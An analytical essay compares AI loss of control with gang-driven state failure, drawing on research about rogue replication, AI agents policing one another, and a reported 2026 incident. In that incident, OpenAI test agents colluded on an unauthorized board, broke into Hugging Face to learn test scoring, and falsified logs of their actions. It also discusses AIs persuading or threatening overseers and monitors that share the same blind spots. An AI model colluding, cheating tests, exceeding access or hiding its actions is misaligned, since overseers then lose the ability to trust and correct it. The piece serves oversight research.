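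A reader of Barak's post raised a further objection, that AI will produce many dangerous technologies within a few years and defenders must stop every one. A 95 percent chance of stopping each of ten independent threats would leave only a 60 percent chance of stopping them all. Barak replied that this assumes an unlimited advantage for attackers. The reader answered that even a limited advantage could be too large to overcome in time, just as nobody in 1825 could have deflected an asteroid.

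Another reader pointed out that AI systems are much more alike than people are, so the ones trusted to police the others could fail for the same reason the others do. A third reader replied that different companies train systems with different values. Defenders that share the attackers' fault add nothing to the defense, so this dispute matters more than the exact ratio of defenders to attackers.

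### A model of AI systems policing one another

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) models a population of AI agents with no human supervision. Agents grow hops or barley and must trade with one another to make beer. Each then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expanding its farm. Generous agents expand more slowly, so selfish ones replace them unless the generous agents refuse to trade with selfish ones.

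Suppose a share p of the agents give away half their beer and trade only with each other. A generous agent finds a willing partner with probability p and reinvests half its beer, so it grows at a rate of p/2. Selfish agents can trade only among themselves, but they reinvest everything and grow at a rate of 1 − p. The generous group increases its share of the population only if p/2 is greater than 1 − p, so it must start with more than two-thirds of the population. If it started with 60 percent, its share would fall.

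Chassang also ran the game with 100 agents controlled by a language model. Each followed a short written list of principles, which changed over the course of the game. Agents that gave beer away without policing anyone soon lost out to selfish ones. The other rules did better:

| Rule the agents started with | Share of beer that went to humans |
|---|---|
| Trade only with agents that share | 21.6% |
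| Trade only with agents that share and also refuse selfish partners | 26.7% |
| The same, but relax the rule when sharing in the population is low | 33.0% |

Sharing declined over time under all three rules. The second rule sustained sharing longer than the first, but the collapse was steeper once selfish agents had established themselves. This resembles the tipping point in Dal Bó and colleagues' model of bribes and threats, where enforcement can look stable until it falls slightly too far. Chassang's agents could read each other's principles before trading, a large advantage that real defenders may not have. The results show that self-policing can fail even when nearly every agent starts out well-behaved, but not how likely that is outside the game.

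### Published comparisons with crime

*The El Chapo model of AI containment* (Said, 2023) used the imprisonment of a drug lord to explain how software confined to a computer could cause harm. El Chapo ran Mexico's Sinaloa cartel from prison through surrogates, bribed nearly everyone there before he escaped, and ordered the murder of a guard who had tried to stop him. Said argued that an AI system could likewise bribe or threaten people into acting for it. He thought AI companies had weaker controls than the prison, because anyone on the internet could talk to their systems and developers were publishing models that anyone could copy. El Chapo's case shows that a prisoner can control people this way, but Said admitted he didn't know how likely an AI system was to do so. El Chapo also had a fortune and armed followers when he went to prison, while an AI system would have to acquire them first.

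Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, wants criminologists to study AI agents as actors as well as tools that criminals use. He separates deviant behavior, which breaks norms, from unlawful behavior, which breaks rules, and from crime. Two agents that distort prices in an online market may be deviant without doing anything illegal. He also asks whether theories developed for human criminals will explain machines, which is a good reason to be cautious about comparing AI with gangs.

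Chassang compares rogue agents to insurgents, who depend on hiding within a larger population. Civilians who feel protected are more willing to inform on insurgents, so he suggests training ordinary AI agents to recognize and report bad behavior by other agents.

None of these works examines how Colombia, Guinea-Bissau or Haiti broke down. The parallels in the table are inferences from those three countries, not published findings.

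| Condition in the three countries | Possible AI counterpart | What someone could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal income large against the state's resources | Money and computing power that an AI system controls without permission | Spending and chip use that no person authorized |
| Police and officials working with criminals | Overseers whom an AI system persuades, pays or threatens | How often trained staff approve harmful requests in tests |
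| Alliances among criminal groups | Cooperation among AI systems that should check one another | How often one system reports another's planted violation |
| Officials relying on armed groups | Defenders who can't work without the systems they watch | How much monitoring would continue without one company's models |
| Gangs with more firepower than the police | Attacks that improve faster than defenses | Success against networks with active defenders |
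| Secret deals and hidden ties | Companies that withhold warnings from outsiders | Time from first sign to disclosure, and how much evidence companies redact |

A triggering event would be as poor a warning sign for AI as it was for the three countries. The obvious trigger is a plan to shut down or replace a system, but companies routinely replace their models.

### Money and computing power

An AI system needs chips and electricity to operate, just as a gang needs guns and money for wages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "rogue replication", in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown, and its copies keep running after the original task ends. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that a population of these copies would have no single off switch, but adds that current systems may have no persistent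 motive to replicate.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has looked for the first step toward this inside the companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the conclusion that such agents could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which agents work without anyone knowing, and may have had a reason to. METR did not report that any had done so. A few hidden agents on a company's own chips would also be far from having an independent income.

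Governments could make it harder for unauthorized copies to operate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registration system that would cut unregistered copies off from payments, data and computing power. It concedes that this can't stop someone from running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on hardware outside the system. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models' lag behind the best closed models in hacking had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, though they may not match the latest jumps in ability.

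*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that governments track the location of advanced chips and stop chip smuggling. These measures would help against a hidden data center, but they would not reveal an AI system using a legitimate company's chips without permission, because the chips would still be in their recorded locations.

### Influence over overseers

In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, the size of the bribe a criminal group must offer depends partly on how reluctant the official is to agree, for example because he would feel guilty. An AI system that convinced an overseer that a dangerous request was harmless would remove much of that reluctance, and it might need neither a bribe nor a threat.

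Stronger technical security could make persuasion more important. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a proposal from RAND, an American research organization, to close off a rogue system's other lines of attack, so that it has to rely on methods that carry a real risk of failure or detection, such as persuading people. An engineer persuaded to turn off a safeguard, for example, is breaking a rule, and colleagues may object. Threats would need more preparation than persuasion. In Said's scenario, an AI system makes threats through a company's automated security or a worker already loyal to it, so it would have to gain some power before it could frighten anyone.

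Corruption among enforcers was the most useful early warning in the three countries, so it is worth testing for directly. In one possible test, an AI system would try to persuade trained staff to approve requests they should refuse.

### Cooperation among AI systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

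Some AI agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Traffickers in Colombia faced the same problem of getting individuals to make sacrifices for something that would benefit everyone. It took a wave of kidnappings to bring the traffickers together, while the AI agents began cooperating within hours.

The agents' goal was much narrower than a gang's. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to cheat on the test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary under the same title that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejects the word "rogue" because the agents did what OpenAI had asked, although they cheated to do it. Some agents refused to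 join, and Chassang quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

The incident shows that separation on paper can fail, but not that an AI monitor would protect an AI offender, because OpenAI had not assigned these agents to check one another. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of violations will together miss only 1 percent if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes.

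Both models in the attack were OpenAI's, and Greenblatt estimates that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. We can therefore learn little from the incident about whether systems from different companies would make the same mistakes or work together. Even an agent that cheats on its own task might report another agent.

### Defenders who need AI

A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence compares defenders who use AI with police officers who need cars to catch criminals in cars. The post predicts that people will rely on AI to patch software, detect fraud and run military defenses. Unlike a police car, however, an AI system could change sides, and the post warns that badly misaligned systems in rival armies might cooperate against both governments.

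Hugging Face already depends on AI for some of its defense. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-assisted system first detected the July attack, and AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened. The security company Deepwatch reports that commercial models' safety rules repeatedly blocked this analysis because the evidence looked like an attack, so the responders switched to open-weight models on their own computers. Open-weight models, which are hard to keep away from a rogue user, thus gave the defenders a backup. METR also had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, because people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in time.

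These defenders benefited from AI, and nobody has reported that the systems they used protected the attackers. Relying on such systems would become dangerous if the defenders had no independent way to check their output. Chassang suggests holding some capable models back from general use, so that a rogue system cannot adapt to them before defenders need them.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* that the law should require AI agents in government to refuse illegal orders, because agents that obey any order could make it easier to abuse power. Guinea-Bissau's traffickers benefited from soldiers who obeyed their commanders regardless of the law.

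### Attack and defense

AISI tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these tests from start to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the test's 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI notes that its test networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and that models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Models may therefore look more formidable in these tests than they would against a defended network, as Escobar's gunmen would have in a city without police. Other tests suggest that models' abilities are still limited. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a 39 percent success rate on hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither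 model solved a challenge at the highest level. Even so, OpenAI said before releasing Astra that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. A model at that level could, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The first rate means almost threefold growth in a year, and the second means almost sixfold.

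The policing argument depends on the balance between attack and defense, and these tests measure only attack. The same skills can help defenders find and fix weaknesses, but organizations also have to install the repairs, which can take much longer than finding the flaws. We would learn more by running the same tests against defenders who use equally capable AI.

An AI's willingness to do harm also has to be judged separately from its ability. In September 2026 AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on other software in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. We can't tell from simulations how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

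### Warnings that don't get through

OpenAI has published a timeline of the signs it had before the Hugging Face attack:

- In mid-May, agents began leaving messages for one another.
- Around May 26, an internal team saw this activity and some forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
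- On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal system, and shut it down.
- On July 7, hacking tests resumed, and by the next day agents had found a new way to communicate.

OpenAI says the leaders in charge of handling incidents did not see the significance of the messages in early July, and that in hindsight some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

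In this case, people inside OpenAI misjudged the warnings before outsiders could assess them. Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were, since we don't know how many similar alarms turned out to be harmless. But the June alarm was about misbehavior that staff had correctly identified, and the mistake was to underestimate how serious it was. Governments made much the same mistake with Haiti, though they had 19 months to act after Crisis Group's warning, while OpenAI had about six weeks after its team first noticed the messages.

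Outsiders depend on AI companies for evidence. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from METR's account of the Hugging Face attack. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but the company allowed only thirty quotations in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. Its agreement with OpenAI also excluded some questions from the investigation, including how well the company's safeguards had worked. Nobody outside an AI company has a source equivalent to the residents of Port-au-Prince, whom researchers could interview without asking the gangs for permission.

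### Where the comparison with gangs fails

Gangs have to recruit, so police can sometimes break one up by removing enough members at once. An AI system could fill every role with copies of itself if it had enough hardware. Haiti's gangs were always a tiny minority, but Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog Cold Takes that AI systems no more capable than people could still defeat them by outnumbering them and working together.

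Copies also make it harder to know when a fight is over. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an AI system from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes the threat. A contained system might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when people restore normal service. Residents of Bel-Air could see the gangs return after security forces drove them out, but an AI system might restart without anyone noticing.

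The AI case also moved much faster. Nearly ten years passed between the founding of MAS and Colombia's ban on extradition, and Haiti's gangs grew for two decades before they attacked the capital together. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went from their first message on the main board to a mass attack in three days. Governments that need a year to authorize a police mission could not respond at that speed, so people would have to agree on most countermeasures in advance. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes, for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow.

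A capable system might also choose to stay quiet, as the Cali cartel did while Escobar drew the state's attention. A low rate of detected cheating could mean that a system rarely cheats or that it hides its cheating well. OpenAI's agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsified entries in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Greenblatt says these were all easy to notice. Chassang fears that weak safeguards could teach agents to hide their cheating better, just as low doses of antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

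Colombia had American help and Haiti eventually received foreign troops, but no outside power is ready to rescue people from an AI system that has spread across many countries. The nearest equivalent is the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to attack each other's AI projects to stop anyone from gaining dominance or losing control of a powerful system. That threat might deter a reckless government, but bombing a data center would do little about copies already running elsewhere. In Gruetzemacher's most severe cases, governments would have to shut down power or other critical infrastructure, which could itself be catastrophic.

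### What inspection can do

AI developers can test a system in ways that no police force could ever test a gang. Nobody could have tested Escobar's response to a new extradition law before Congress passed it, but developers can put the same system through thousands of situations, change one detail at a time, and read much of its written reasoning. METR received about 1,300 transcripts that included such reasoning.

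Researchers can also test a monitor by planting violations, then measuring how many it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. If an AI system completes 3,000 independent trials without a violation, researchers can be about 95 percent confident that its violation rate is below one in 1,000 under the same conditions. People who study state failure can't run such trials and have to wait for real events.

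But a system may face different conditions in use than in testing, and it may behave better when it recognizes a test. Even one violation per 1,000 tasks would mean 1,000 violations in a million tasks. Test results also go out of date quickly when the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles in less than five months. Inspection works best while the developer has sole control of a system, because after publishing the weights, the developer can no longer examine every copy or switch them all off.
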